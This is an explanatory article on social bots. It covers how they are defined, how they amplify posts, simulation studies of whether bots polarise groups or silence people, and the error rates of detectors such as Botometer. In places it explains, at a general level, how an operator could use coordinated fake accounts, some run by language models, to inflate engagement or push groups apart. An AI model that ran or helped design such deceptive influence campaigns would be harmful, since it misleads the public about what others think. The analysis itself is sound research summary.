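# How social bots spread divisive content and affect polarisation and echo chambers

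## What social bots are and what they are said to do

A social bot is a social media account that presents itself as a person but is run wholly or largely by software. It has a name, a history of posts and usually a photograph, and people see it in the same feeds and reply threads where they see each other. Most of what researchers know about social bots comes from Twitter (now X), which attracted both bots and researchers because it let outside programs read and post from its early years.

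Social bots were being used in politics by 2010. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, describe how a small network of automated accounts ran a smear campaign against a candidate in a Massachusetts special election that year, and how a year later bots clogged the hashtags that Russian activists were using to discuss their presidential election. The 2016 American election made the subject famous. A review of the field, the Social Science Research Council's *Automation*, cites a count by Bessi and Ferrara of about 400,000 Twitter bots, which had posted almost 4 million tweets about that election, nearly a fifth of the total. Bessi and Ferrara also warned that bots could polarise political conversation further. Counts like theirs rely on detection software that often mistakes people for bots. They also do not show how the tweets affected the people who read them,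 which is what most of the dispute about social bots concerns.

### Accounts that people confuse with social bots

Many automated accounts openly say that they are automated. X's *About automated account labels* gives examples such as early warning systems for disasters and bots that help people find vaccine appointments. X's *Developer Agreement* requires the operator of such an account to switch on a label that reads "automated" and to state in the profile that the account is a bot and who runs it. These accounts are not social bots because they do not pass as people.

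A troll account is a deceptive account that a person runs, often for pay. The best-known employer of trolls is the Internet Research Agency, a company near St Petersburg that reportedly had hundreds of bloggers posting pro-Russian material under invented names. Gorwa and Guilbeault prefer to call these accounts "sockpuppets", and they criticise press coverage of "Russian bots" for lumping automated and hand-run accounts together. Researchers also blur this distinction. Gorwa and Guilbeault mention an experiment by Munger in which the experimenter ran the so-called bots by hand. Findings about Russian accounts therefore apply to bots only to the extent that software ran the accounts, which is often unclear.

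Some accounts are partly automated and fall between bots and trolls. Some researchers call them cyborgs, but nobody has settled how much automation makes an account a cyborg. Gorwa and Guilbeault ask whether the term covers a person who schedules tweets in advance, or a BBC account that posts automatically under occasional supervision. They also cite supporters who let software operate their real profiles for political purposes during the 2017 British general election. The Social Science Research Council describes a case in Turkey in which attackers used real people's accounts for short periods to push topics into Twitter's trending list, and neither the owners nor the bot detectors noticed.

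Real people can also act together, and the result may look much like a network of bots. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, count boycotts and protests as coordinated behaviour alongside disinformation campaigns. Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" in 2018 for groups of pages or people who work together to mislead others about their identity or their activity. In 2021 it added a category for networks of mostly authentic users who organise to break its rules and do harm. Coordination and fakery are separate properties. As *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) points out, activists can be both coordinated and genuine, while one person with one fake account is inauthentic but not coordinated. Software detects coordination fairly well but has had much less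 success in telling genuine coordination from fake.

### Why researchers' definitions differ

In *What is a Social Media Bot?*, Ng and Carley (2025) collected eighteen academic definitions from 2016 to 2024. Several require only that software control the account, in some cases only in part. Others add that the account must imitate human users, and a few include harm, defining a bot as a "malicious" agent or one that exists to spread misinformation. The definitions differ partly by discipline, as computer scientists tend to focus on technical traits and social scientists on social implications, according to *Exploring social bots* (2024). In *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Stieglitz, Brachten and colleagues (2017) reviewed 103 papers and found that 52 called some bots or their behaviour "malicious". They proposed classifying bots by whether the account imitates a person and, separately,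 by what its operator intends.

The definition of a bot affects how many a study counts. If automation is enough, a newspaper's headline feed is a bot. If the account must also be deceptive, the feed no longer counts, and if it must also have a political aim, neither do the thousands of fake profiles that sell sunglasses. Two teams using different definitions could report very different totals for the same million accounts. For the same reason, Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, object to critics who test a detector against a definition its makers never used.

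Definitions that include malice have a worse problem, because they make "bots do harm" at least partly true by definition, and no study could find otherwise. Cresci and colleagues avoid this by asking only whether an account is totally or partially automated, which they regard as an objective criterion. Ng and Carley also leave purpose out. The usual sense of "social bot" requires that the account pass as a person, which reintroduces some judgement because a profile can be more or less convincing. But bots are mostly accused of deception, and a definition that left it out would also cover bots that post weather reports.

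### What a bot can do on a platform

A bot operates an account either through the platform's application programming interface (API), a set of commands that lets a program do what a user does by tapping a screen, or by controlling a web browser and simulating clicks. Either way, the bot can search for posts that contain a given word and act on them as instructed.

A social bot uses the ordinary features of a platform. It can post, like posts and vote in polls. It can follow an account, which raises that account's follower total, or repost someone else's message, which shows it to the bot's own followers and adds one to the count beneath it. It can reply, so that its text appears under a post that others are already reading, or mention a user by name, which typically sends that user a notification. Simple bots take their text from a fixed list or copy other people's posts, while newer bots,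 called LLM-run accounts, use a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to write it.

These actions have little effect when only one account performs them. An operator with 200 accounts can have one post a claim and the other 199 repost it within a minute. Users then see a count of 199 reposts beside the claim, and the platform's ranking software may treat that count as a sign of interest and show the post to people who follow none of the 200 accounts. Researchers call this amplification, which means raising the number of people who see a message by reposting it, replying with it or adding to its engagement counts. It is called astroturfing when the operator aims to make a campaign look like a spontaneous popular movement. The rules in X's *Authenticity* (2025) forbid using multiple accounts to boost trending topics or to engage with the same posts and polls, as well as the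 paid inflation of likes, reposts, views and follows.

Bots can affect online discussion just by replying to posts. INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025) summarises a study in which Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov examined CommentRobot, a bot that uses a language model to comment on users' posts on the Chinese platform Weibo. They analysed more than 106,000 posts by 64,000 users from January 2024 and ran an online experiment with 348 people. Posts on which the bot had commented drew 23% more comments and 11% more likes, and the new commenters were often talking to each other rather than to the bot. Users who received the bot's comments did not post more afterwards. The account has "robot" in its name, so the study offers little evidence about bots that pose as people, but it does suggest that a bot can start a conversation among people without persuading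 them of anything.

### Separation, distance and dislike

Much of the research on bots and division starts with a map of a retweet network, in which each dot is an account and a link between two dots means that one reposted the other. People mostly repost what they agree with, so the dots tend to form clusters, which researchers often interpret as political camps. An echo chamber is a part of a network in which people mostly see views they already hold. Polarisation is a separate concept and takes at least two forms. Ideological polarisation means that groups move further apart in their views on issues, and affective polarisation means that groups increasingly dislike and distrust each other, whatever their positions.

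An invented example shows how two groups can be separate in a network but hold similar opinions. A town is planning a tram line, and ten residents discuss it online, five from the north side of the river and five from the south. Over a month they repost each other forty times, and 38 of those reposts are between people on the same side, because people follow their neighbours. A map of the reposts therefore shows two clusters with few links between them. Each resident then rates the tram from 0 (scrap it) to 10 (build it at once). *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of 11-point scale among the common survey measures. The northerners answer 5, 5, 6, 6 and 6, and the southerners answer 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6, so their averages are 5.6 and 5.4, a difference of only 0.2 points.

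Suppose that a year later the averages are 2 and 9. This is ideological polarisation, though the map of reposts may look exactly as it did before. Suppose instead that the averages have not moved, but each side's rating of its warmth towards the other has fallen from 7 out of 10 to 3. This is affective polarisation, even though everyone still agrees about the tram. A researcher with only the map could not tell these towns apart.

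How common echo chambers appear to be depends heavily on which of these things a study measures. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covered 129 studies published up to the end of 2023. Of these, 76 supported the idea that social media sort people into echo chambers, 27 had mixed results and 26 found little or no support. These counts don't settle the question, because they depend partly on the methods used. Eighty-five of the studies applied computational methods to platform data, mostly looking for clusters of like-minded accounts, and such studies often find echo chambers. Surveys that ask about everything a person reads and watches, including newspapers and television, tend not to. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues also suspect that studies with negative results have been harder to publish.

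Even on one platform, whether a study finds polarisation or separate camps can depend on the kind of link it measures. Hartmann and colleagues cite work on Weibo in which reposting was associated with polarisation and commenting with consensus, and a study of Catalan politicians on Twitter that found separate camps in one network of ties but not in the retweet network. Several studies also found Facebook more segregated than Reddit, while hardly any had looked at TikTok or Instagram. In a more recent survey, *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) still find no single agreed definition of an echo chamber. They list bots among the "external amplifiers" that may deepen isolation.

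The separation may also be between platforms. Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem*, scored users of six platforms by the political leaning of the news sites they linked to, around the American elections of 2020 and 2024. Twitter's users had shifted to the right by 2024, while the newer platform Bluesky was strongly left-leaning. Combined, the two groups looked much like Twitter's users in 2020, although the researchers call this comparison qualitative. Someone who studied only Twitter would have seen a large political change and might have looked for a culprit, such as bots, when much of the change may have come from people leaving.

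### The accusation, link by link

Ferrara, Varol and colleagues (2014), in *The Rise of Social Bots*, acknowledged that many bots are benign but warned that people could design others to persuade, smear or deceive. The accusations against bots have since grown, and can be set out as four claims.

1. Bots increase the spread of a message.
2. People see it.
3. Because it keeps coming up, or looks popular, they believe it or think that many others do.
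4. Groups then move further apart, in opinion or in feeling.

Bots can spread a message without people seeing it, believing it or becoming more polarised. They can repost each other and raise a message's share count even if no person sees it. Gorwa and Guilbeault describe a case in which a researcher used Facebook's advertising tools to estimate that posts from Russian-linked pages had been viewed more than a hundred million times around the 2016 US election. Others replied that automated accounts might have produced some of those views, and that there was no way to tell how many came from Americans. People who see a message may scroll past it or disbelieve it. And if a belief spreads equally through both political camps, they remain as far apart as before.

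An account that only insults people could also raise hostility between groups without changing anyone's beliefs, which would skip the third claim in the chain.

No single method tests all four links. Di Marco, Bonetti and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media*, set out what each can do. Records of who reposted whom cover millions of accounts and suit the first claim, but they contain little about what people saw and rarely establish cause. They are also only as reliable as the method used to identify bots. Laboratory and survey experiments can isolate the effect of repetition or a high count on belief, but in settings much simpler than a real feed. Field experiments test causes on real platforms, usually with the platform's help, though some researchers have run their own bots instead. Networks that a platform has exposed as fake leave less doubt about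 who ran the accounts. Surveys record people's beliefs about bots, which may have effects of their own. Only agent-based models, which simulate many simple artificial people who follow rules and influence one another, cover the whole chain, because the modeller has written every link into the rules.

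## What models say a small number of bots could do

Modellers can run the same simulated population with and without bots and compare the results, which is impossible on a real platform. They also know exactly which accounts are bots. Several teams have used simulations to ask how few bots it would take to sway a large group of people. Some found that one bot among a hundred or more people could be enough, but the answers depend heavily on the rules the modellers chose for the people.

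### Averaging and stubbornness

Many models of opinion assume that people average the opinions of others. *The influence of community structure on opinion expression* (Cabrera, Ross and colleagues, 2021) describes two classic versions. In the DeGroot model, people repeatedly adopt the average opinion of their neighbours in a network. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, people also keep some weight on the opinion they started with. A bot is easy to add to either model because it posts one opinion and never changes it. Modellers call such an agent a zealot.

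Suppose that opinions about some proposal run from −1 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly in favour), and that everyone in a group starts at x0. In each round they all read a feed in which a share b of the posts comes from bots at opinion 1 and the rest comes from other members of the group. Each person then forms a new opinion, giving weight a to x0 and weight 1 − a to the average of the feed. If the group's current opinion is x, its next opinion is

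a·x0 + (1 − a)·(b + (1 − b)·x)

The group stops moving when this equals x, which happens at

x = (a·x0 + (1 − a)·b) / (a + (1 − a)·b)

This is a weighted average of people's initial opinion, with weight a, and the bots' opinion, with weight (1 − a)·b. The other people in the feed do not appear in the formula because they only pass on a mixture of these two opinions.

Suppose a group starts at 0 and one post in twenty in its feed comes from a bot (b = 0.05). If people put no weight on their initial opinion (a = 0), they end up at 1, in full agreement with the bots. With a weight of 0.2 they stop at about 0.17, and with a weight of 0.5 they stop at about 0.05, a change so small that a survey might miss it.

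When a = 0, the group would eventually reach 1 even if only one post in a thousand came from a bot, because nothing pulls people back. The share of bot posts only affects how quickly this happens. At one post in twenty, the group passes 0.5 after 14 rounds and 0.9 after 45. A model of this kind without stubborn people will always end with the bots winning, so when a simulation finds that a single bot can take over a crowd, the reason may be that it left stubborn people out.

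Whether bots drive groups apart depends on whom they address. In one example, two groups never read each other's posts. One starts at +0.2 and the other at −0.2, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.05 in both.

| What the bots post | First group ends at | Second group ends at | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| +1 to the first group, −1 to the second | +0.33 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| Posts averaging 0 to both groups | +0.17 | −0.17 | 0.33 |
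| +1 to both groups | +0.33 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

Bots that push each group outwards widen the gap between the groups by two-thirds. Bots whose posts average 0 narrow it. Bots that post +1 to everybody also narrow it, although their message is extreme and one-sided, because they move the second group further than the first. In this model, any message that reaches both groups equally brings them closer together, so an operator who wants to divide them has to send each group a different message or reach only one group.

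All this assumes that people move towards whatever they read. Starnini and colleagues also list models with "distancing", in which people move away from some of the opinions they meet, and models with "bounded confidence", in which they ignore opinions too far from their own. With distancing, bots that post +1 to everybody could push the second group further below zero and so widen the gap.

### Silencing people without persuading them

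Bots might also change what people say without changing their opinions. According to Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's spiral of silence theory, people on both sides of a controversial issue sense which view prevails around them, and those who think they are outnumbered keep quiet for fear of isolation. Their silence makes their side look even smaller, so more of them fall quiet. The side that comes to dominate the discussion may be a minority that was more vocal.

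Suppose a woman opposes a new policy and follows eight people who discuss it, four on each side. If she also follows one bot that argues for the policy, she sees five accounts in favour and four against. If she then stops posting, her followers see one fewer opponent, and some of them may begin to feel outnumbered too.

Ross and colleagues applied this idea to bots in an agent-based model, whose rules of behaviour Cabrera and colleagues later reused. Its agents become more or less willing to voice their opinion depending on what their neighbours in the network say. As in online networks, a few accounts have very many links and any two accounts are only a few steps apart. The simulations ended in a visible consensus, and 60–70% of the time the most central agent determined which side won. Bots making up 2–4% of the network could be enough to reverse the climate of opinion in two out of three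 cases.

That figure applies to a highly polarised population and depends on the bots' position in the network and how densely linked the network is. When two camps are closely matched, a few bots can determine which one falls quiet. The same bots would probably achieve much less against an already dominant side.

The spiral of silence also differs from polarisation, because private opinions stay the same while public discussion becomes more uniform. A bot campaign that set off such a spiral would give people a false idea of what others think, but might not move the two camps apart.

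The separate communities that people fear as echo chambers may also protect a minority opinion from bots meant to make its holders feel alone. Cabrera and colleagues ran the same kind of simulation on networks made up of communities, with more links within each one than between them. The minority opinion was more likely to survive somewhere when the communities were small and numerous. When the communities had more links to one another, a single spiral was more likely to silence one side everywhere.

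How strongly real people respond to an apparent majority is a separate question. Cabrera and colleagues cite research in which what people saw online only slightly affected their estimate of public opinion. For *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) surveyed active members of political communities on Reddit about their willingness to post on contentious topics, to compare members' private views with the views people post. Studies like this could give modellers a realistic figure for how easily people fall quiet.

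### Influence that passes through other people

Bots seem to have few human contacts, yet some of what they post travels widely. Keijzer and Mäs (2021) proposed in *The strength of weak bots* that bots may be influential because they have few contacts. Their model places 144 people in a ring and links each to the 12 nearest. Each person holds three beliefs, each with three possible values. For example, a belief about the origin of the coronavirus might be that it came from animals, a weapons programme or a theft at a laboratory.

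At each step of the model, a random person sends a neighbour a message about a belief on which they differ. The neighbour adopts the sender's belief with a probability equal to the share of beliefs they already have in common. If they agree on two beliefs out of three, the chance is two in three, and if they agree on nothing, neither can influence the other. A single bot follows the same rules, but its beliefs never change and one of them is new to everyone else. Keijzer and Mäs varied the share of people with a link to the bot and the share of all messages that came from it, each from 5% to 95%. They ran each of the 100 combinations 25 times.

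The new belief generally spread further when the bot had fewer contacts and posted less. In the researchers' simplest statistical fit, raising the bot's contacts from the lowest level to the highest cut the share of people who ended up with the belief by about 17 percentage points, and raising its activity from lowest to highest cut it by about 21 points.

A very active bot spreads a new belief less widely than a quieter one because it converts its contacts quickly and on every belief. They are left with little in common with their friends, who stop listening to them before the belief can spread further. A quieter bot changes its contacts more slowly, so they stay similar enough to their friends to pass the belief on. The very active bot also did worse among its own contacts. Keijzer and Mäs suggest that this is because contacts who dropped the belief had no friends who could pass it back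 to them.

But on the same fit, the single bot still converted about half of the population at its strongest, compared with about nine-tenths at its weakest. The people in this model have no stubbornness, so they can drop any belief and nothing draws them back to the one they started with, much as in the averaging model with a = 0.

Keijzer and Mäs changed several other assumptions to test whether the effect held. It did when people sent messages to all their contacts at once, when the network was a grid, and when links ran in only one direction, as they do between followers and the accounts they follow. Posting more often did help the bot in one case, when it had links only to the least connected twelfth of the population. The researchers still call the advantage of weak bots a "largely untested hypothesis".

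A bot could also affect people who have never come across it, through the software that chooses what they see. This software, called a recommender, learns from everybody's behaviour, so reactions to a bot's posts could change what it shows to other users. Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian (2022), in *Bots influence opinion dynamics without direct human-bot interaction*, simulated 100 people with opinions between 0 and 1, initially averaging 0.5. At each step, a simple recommender showed each person the opinion from someone else that they seemed most likely to engage with. People preferred opinions that were confident or close to their own. If they engaged, they revised their opinion using a version of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence.

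Pescetelli and colleagues simulated the effect of a single bot that held its opinion at 0.8. They ran the simulation 100 times with the bot and 100 times without it, using the same random starting values, so that each simulated person could be compared with a counterpart in a run without the bot. Although only about two people engaged with the bot at each step, the average opinion shifted by more than ten percentage points, and individual shifts ranged from 11 to 15 points. With the bot present, the recommender also learned to treat a difference of opinion as less of an obstacle to engagement.

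The paper's title claims more than the simulation shows. In the main runs, the recommender was active for 90 of the 100 steps. Two people engaged with the bot at each of those steps, which makes about 180 engagements in a population of 100. Many people therefore probably met the bot and could then influence others in the ordinary way. Comparing runs with and without the bot measures the combined effect of contact with the bot, influence between people, and the recommender. To isolate the recommender's effect, the researchers would need a run in which the bot posts as before but the recommender learns nothing from reactions to it.

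The starting point also favoured the bot. The population began undecided, and different runs ended near opposite extremes, so a small early push could have large consequences. When Pescetelli and colleagues removed the bot after 40 steps, the final shift was much smaller than when it stayed.

*A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a review of research on mixed groups of people and software, argues that bots with little effect on any one person can still have large collective effects through persistence, good placement and numbers. The review presents these indirect chain reactions as the way bots actually influence public opinion, but a simulation can't establish that. It adds that bots are not necessarily more effective than people.

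### Competing for attention

Bots might do harm just by taking up space in feeds that people have little time to read. Lou, Flammini and Menczer modelled this in *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (2019), and Truong and colleagues developed the model further in a version published in 2024. The 2019 simulations used networks of 1,000 or 10,000 accounts, each with a feed of limited length. At each step, an account either posts something new or reposts an item from its feed, favouring more appealing items. The appeal of an item written by a person matches its quality. Bots' items have no quality but are at least as appealing as the rest.

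Lou and colleagues then varied the chance that a person follows any given bot. The average quality of the posts circulating among people fell abruptly once people followed about 1% of the bots. Above that level, making the bots' posts especially appealing made little difference.

This 1% is the share of the operator's bots that a typical person follows, not the share of accounts that are bots. If an operator has 1,000 bots, the average person follows ten of them, which would be hard to achieve if real bots have as few human contacts as Keijzer and Mäs report.

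Aiming the bots at popular accounts helped the operator surprisingly little. When people followed few of the bots, targeting popular accounts did slightly more damage than finding followers at random. Above the 1% level it did less, because the junk filled the limited room in popular accounts' feeds and left many other feeds fairly clean. Keijzer and Mäs also found little advantage in linking their bot to the best-connected people.

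The two models differ, however, on the effect of having more followers. In Lou and colleagues' model, a bot does more damage the more human followers it has, but in Keijzer and Mäs's model, a bot with too many followers becomes less effective. Much of this difference comes from the assumption about whom people listen to. People in the first model repost whatever appeals to them, whoever sent it, while people in the second stop listening to those unlike themselves. A platform deciding which bots to remove first would therefore reach different answers depending on which assumption its modellers chose.

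Lou and colleagues also compared their results with platform data. On both Facebook and Twitter, low-quality stories were about as likely to become popular as better ones. Their model reproduces this pattern only when it includes bots. On Twitter, as probable bots posted more links to an article from a low-credibility source, the number of links from probable humans rose more than proportionally. The model produces a similar curve, but in the example they plot, each person has a 50% chance of following each bot, far above the 1% threshold.

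A match like this means that bots could have produced the pattern, but so could other causes. Some members of the same team had earlier explained the Facebook data with a version of the model that had no bots, only people overloaded with information. They later found an error in their analysis and retracted the paper. The agents in the 2019 model have no political opinions, so it can help explain how junk spreads but not whether junk divides people.

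Kainz, Sulik and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks*, also treat attention as scarce, but their agents have to work out whom to trust. The 50 agents talk only about how honest each of them is. Their actual honesty ranges from one agent who always lies to one who never does. Liars give themselves away in about one lie in ten, and listeners take this into account when they judge a message.

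The most dishonest agent is a "mass influencing agent" that tries to make everyone believe it is honest. It praises itself to large audiences. In private, it seeks out and flatters other dishonest agents, who praise it in return. The influencer represents any source of mass propaganda, and Kainz and colleagues note that real campaigns often use bots to produce propaganda in large volumes.

Ordinary agents normally prefer to talk about agents they already know. Under this rule, the influencer did best in small-world networks, where short paths connect close-knit groups. Its reputation for honesty there often ended above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, although its true honesty was 0. An agent that lied as much but did not use the influencer's tactics usually reached about 0.4. When everyone chose topics at random, the influencer's reputation fell to about 0.1.

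After the change, the influencer was still central and agents still heard from it often, but they spent more time discussing one another, which gave them a better basis for deciding whom to trust. In small-world networks, the influencer's average reputation fell even when only a quarter of the agents varied their topics, and those agents judged the influencer most accurately.

Whether the lying influencer's propaganda polarised agents depended on the structure of the network. In small-world networks, agents tended to agree about the influencer, even when they were wrong. In ring-like networks, where agents have very few contacts, those close to the influencer admired it while those further away did not, so a high reputation went together with high polarisation.

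Kainz and colleagues tested only one influencer, whereas real campaigns have many sources that may cooperate or compete. The agents in their model have no political identity and nothing at stake except their reputations. Choosing at random among 50 topics is also a drastic change of habit, and real readers could only approximate it.

### Division in simulations without bots

A simulated network can split into camps without bots. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a platform with 500 users, each played by a large language model. These users represent people, and none is used to manipulate the others. Each has a profile based on a respondent to a large American election survey, including age, income, religion and party. They can post about news stories, repost and follow one another, and each run lasts 10,000 steps.

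The users sorted themselves by party, and on average about 92% of follow links stayed within a political group. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with an index that runs from −1, when every link stays within a group, to 1, when every link crosses between groups. The index averaged −0.84. More partisan users also attracted more followers and reposts, but these correlations were weak, at about 0.1.

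The researchers' claim that this happened without recommendation algorithms is not quite right, because in the basic version half of each feed consisted of posts from accounts that the user did not follow, with popular posts given priority. Better evidence for it comes from another version, which showed those posts in order of time, regardless of popularity. Attention was then spread much more evenly among users, but the separation by party did not decrease. Showing people more posts from the other party also had little effect. The most effective of six changes, giving priority to posts that scored well for empathy and reasoning, moved the index only to −0.74.

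These results depend on how accurately a language model imitates people. A model playing a Republican or a Democrat may exaggerate how partisans behave, and Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge the risk of built-in bias. Two other language models produced similar patterns, which supports the results a little, but all the models could share the same bias. The simulation also measures who follows whom, not whether opinions moved apart or hostility grew.

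Simpler agents also split into separate groups. Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, simulated 500 agents who average the opinions they see but ignore any too far from their own. The agents can also drop an account they disagree with and follow a more agreeable one. The network tended to separate before opinions diverged when the recommender favoured posts close to a user's own opinion, but opinions typically diverged first when it suggested accounts with shared contacts. Reposting by ordinary users strengthened the echo chambers by amplifying small differences of opinion that would otherwise have had little effect.

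A divided network is therefore poor evidence of bot activity, since ordinary choices about whom to follow can produce one. Bots might still deepen a division, but neither of these simulations can test this because neither includes manipulating accounts. To test it, researchers would need to add bots to a population that already separates on its own and measure how much further apart it moves.

### Assumptions and data

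The modellers warn against reading their numbers as forecasts. Kainz and colleagues describe their results as "conceptual mechanisms rather than direct empirical predictions". Pescetelli and colleagues write that their findings are specific to their choice of parameters and may not generalise well. When they tried other starting opinions, their bot had more influence the further it was from the average. In Keijzer and Mäs's model, by contrast, a bot that has nothing in common with a person has no direct influence on that person.

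It helps to check a result under many different assumptions, as Keijzer and Mäs did more than most, but this shows only that the result holds across a range of simulated platforms. To find out which of these resembles a real one, modellers have to estimate from data how firmly people hold their views, whom they listen to and how they react to disagreement, and few have done so. Lou and colleagues compared their model's output with platform records, and Larooij and Törnberg took their users' profiles from a survey, but neither team estimated how much a bot's post changes a real person's opinion.

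Starnini and colleagues say that researchers are still working to tie models more closely to data, and that much of the available data gives only indirect or biased information about opinions. Larooij and Törnberg say that simulations with language models are even harder to fit to data than conventional models. Each of their runs took several hours, which limited how many settings they could try.

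Even good data on opinions might not show how much the bots had done. Suppose a survey finds that a group's opinion has moved from 0 to 0.17. In the averaging model, this could mean that people put a weight of 0.2 on their initial opinion and bots wrote 5% of what they read. It could equally mean that the weight was 0.5 and bots wrote 20%. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to know what share of posts came from bots, which detection software cannot reliably measure.

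## How researchers decide which accounts are bots, and how often they are wrong

Outside researchers can see an account's profile, posts and contacts, but not who or what operates it. They have to infer that, and for a dataset of a million accounts they use software to do it. Studies of Twitter most often used Botometer, a detector that a team at Indiana University released in 2014 under the name BotOrNot. By May 2022, a Google Scholar search for the two names returned 1,720 results, according to *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022). Gallwitz and Kreil argue that most of the accounts such studies counted as bots were run by people.

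### From labelled accounts to a score

Botometer is a supervised classifier, which means it learns from examples that people have already labelled. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020), a survey of AI projects, describes how four volunteers judged whether each account in part of the training data was a bot. Other examples came from older collections. By 2019 the training data contained 57,155 accounts labelled as bots and 30,853 labelled as people.

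Gallwitz and Kreil doubt many of these labels. The largest group of "bots" were spammy or promotional accounts from 2009 and 2010. The researchers who collected them had called them "content polluters" and had not claimed that software ran them. Other accounts were labelled bots because they had apparently joined "follow trains", in which political activists follow one another to gain followers quickly. A detector trained on such examples may learn to recognise spammers and keen activists as well as bots.

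The software then turns each account into a list of numbers, called features. Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016) reported in *BotOrNot* that Botometer used more than a thousand. The features include the account's age, how often it tweets, how many followers its contacts typically have, who retweets whom among the accounts around it, and the grammar and emotional tone of its posts.

A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees, learns which combinations of features go with which label. Each tree classifies an account as "bot" or "person" through a series of yes-or-no questions, which might include whether it posts more than 60 times a day and, if so, whether it is less than a month old. The trees differ because each is trained on a different random portion of the examples. Botometer converts their combined output into a bot score from 0 to 1, which its website displays on a scale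 from 0 to 5.

The chance that an account is a bot depends on both its score and how common bots are, so a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance. Suppose an account's features are four times as common among bots as among people. If half of all accounts are bots, the chance that this one is a bot is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. If 15% are bots, the chance is (0.15 × 4)/(0.15 × 4 + 0.85), or about 41%. If 5% are bots, it is about 17%.

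Botometer's ordinary score assumes that roughly half of the accounts it scores are bots. Version 3 added a second number, the complete automation probability, which assumes 15%. Gallwitz and Kreil point out that the 15% estimate came from an earlier version of Botometer and that nobody had checked it by hand.

### Choosing a threshold

To count bots, a researcher has to pick a threshold score and call every account above it a bot. Botometer's makers advised against this on their website, calling it "probably not the best way to think about" the score. Many researchers did it anyway, with different thresholds. *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) cites a Pew Research Center study that used 0.43 and a study of German party followers by Keller and Klinger that used 0.76. A third team used 0.25 on the complete automation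 probability.

The threshold a researcher chooses can largely determine how many accounts count as bots. When Gallwitz and Kreil scored the followers of German parties in 2019, 67% counted as bots at a threshold of 0.5 and 52% at 0.76. Researchers can therefore set the threshold low if they expect many bots, or high if they expect few, and get the result they expected. Gallwitz and Kreil call this circular reasoning, because choosing a threshold means assuming how common bots are, which is what the study was meant to measure.

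### Why most flagged accounts can be people

A detector can classify most accounts correctly and still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose 5% of 10,000 accounts are bots, and a detector correctly identifies 80% of the bots and 90% of the people. It would flag 400 of the 500 bots, but also 950 of the 9,500 people.

The detector has flagged 1,350 of the 10,000 accounts, so a study that counted every flag would report that 13.5% of accounts are bots, when the true share is 5%. Only 400 of the flagged accounts, or 30%, are bots. The false positives outnumber the bots because the sample contains far more people than bots. If there were no bots, the same detector would still flag 1,000 people, and the study would report that 10% of accounts are bots.

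Anyone who knows the detector's error rates can correct the total. Let p be the true prevalence, s the share of bots that the detector catches and c the share of people that it clears. The share of accounts flagged, f, is then

f = s·p + (1 − c)·(1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.135 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.035 / 0.70 = 0.05, the true 5%.

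The correction also avoids the circularity, because a researcher needs to know only how often the detector errs, not the prevalence of bots in advance. But the error rates must be those for the population being studied, and small differences in them can change the result a lot. If a study has flagged 13.5% of accounts and the detector catches 80% of bots, the corrected estimate varies as follows with the share of human accounts that the detector correctly labels as human.

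| Share of people cleared | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 95% | 11.3% |
| 93% | 8.9% |
| 90% | 5.0% |
| 87% | 0.7% |
| 85% | −2.3% |

A shift of three percentage points in one error rate can nearly double the estimate or reduce it almost to zero. At 85% the estimate is negative, which is impossible, so the assumed error rates cannot be right for this population. The error rate of a detector tested on American accounts in 2017 may easily differ by three points on German accounts in 2019.

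Researchers can correct for these errors by checking some accounts by hand in the population they are studying, including some that the detector cleared. In the example, someone who checked 200 flagged accounts and 200 cleared ones would expect to find about 59 bots in the first sample and about two in the second. If the second sample contained none, the estimated share of bots would be 4%, and if it contained five, about 6%. Both estimates are far better than 13.5%, provided the checker can recognise a bot.

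Researchers often published figures for Twitter without such a check, and the figures measure different things. The Pew study found that automated accounts had posted two-thirds of tweeted links to popular websites. Keller and Klinger reported that 9.9% of German party followers were bots, and Dunn and colleagues found that 3.8% of accounts tweeting about vaccines were bots. A few busy accounts can post a large share of links, so these figures would differ even if every account were labelled correctly. The prevalence of bots on Twitter came into dispute in 2022, when Elon Musk cited the number of bots as a reason to abandon his purchase of the company. Cresci and colleagues treat that dispute as an example of how hard bots are to count.

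### How mistakes distort findings about what bots do

Researchers who compare bots with people can also underestimate the difference between them, because many of the accounts flagged as bots belong to people. Suppose that in the population above, 20% of the average bot's posts are hostile, compared with 10% of the average person's. If the 950 people wrongly flagged are typical, the flagged accounts will average 13% and the rest 10%, so researchers will measure a difference of three percentage points instead of the real ten.

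Suppose that those 950 people are committed partisans whose posts are hostile 40% of the time, while everyone else stays at 10%. The flagged accounts now average 34%, so bots appear to be 24 points more hostile than people. The real difference is seven points, and most of the hostility attributed to bots came from the partisans.

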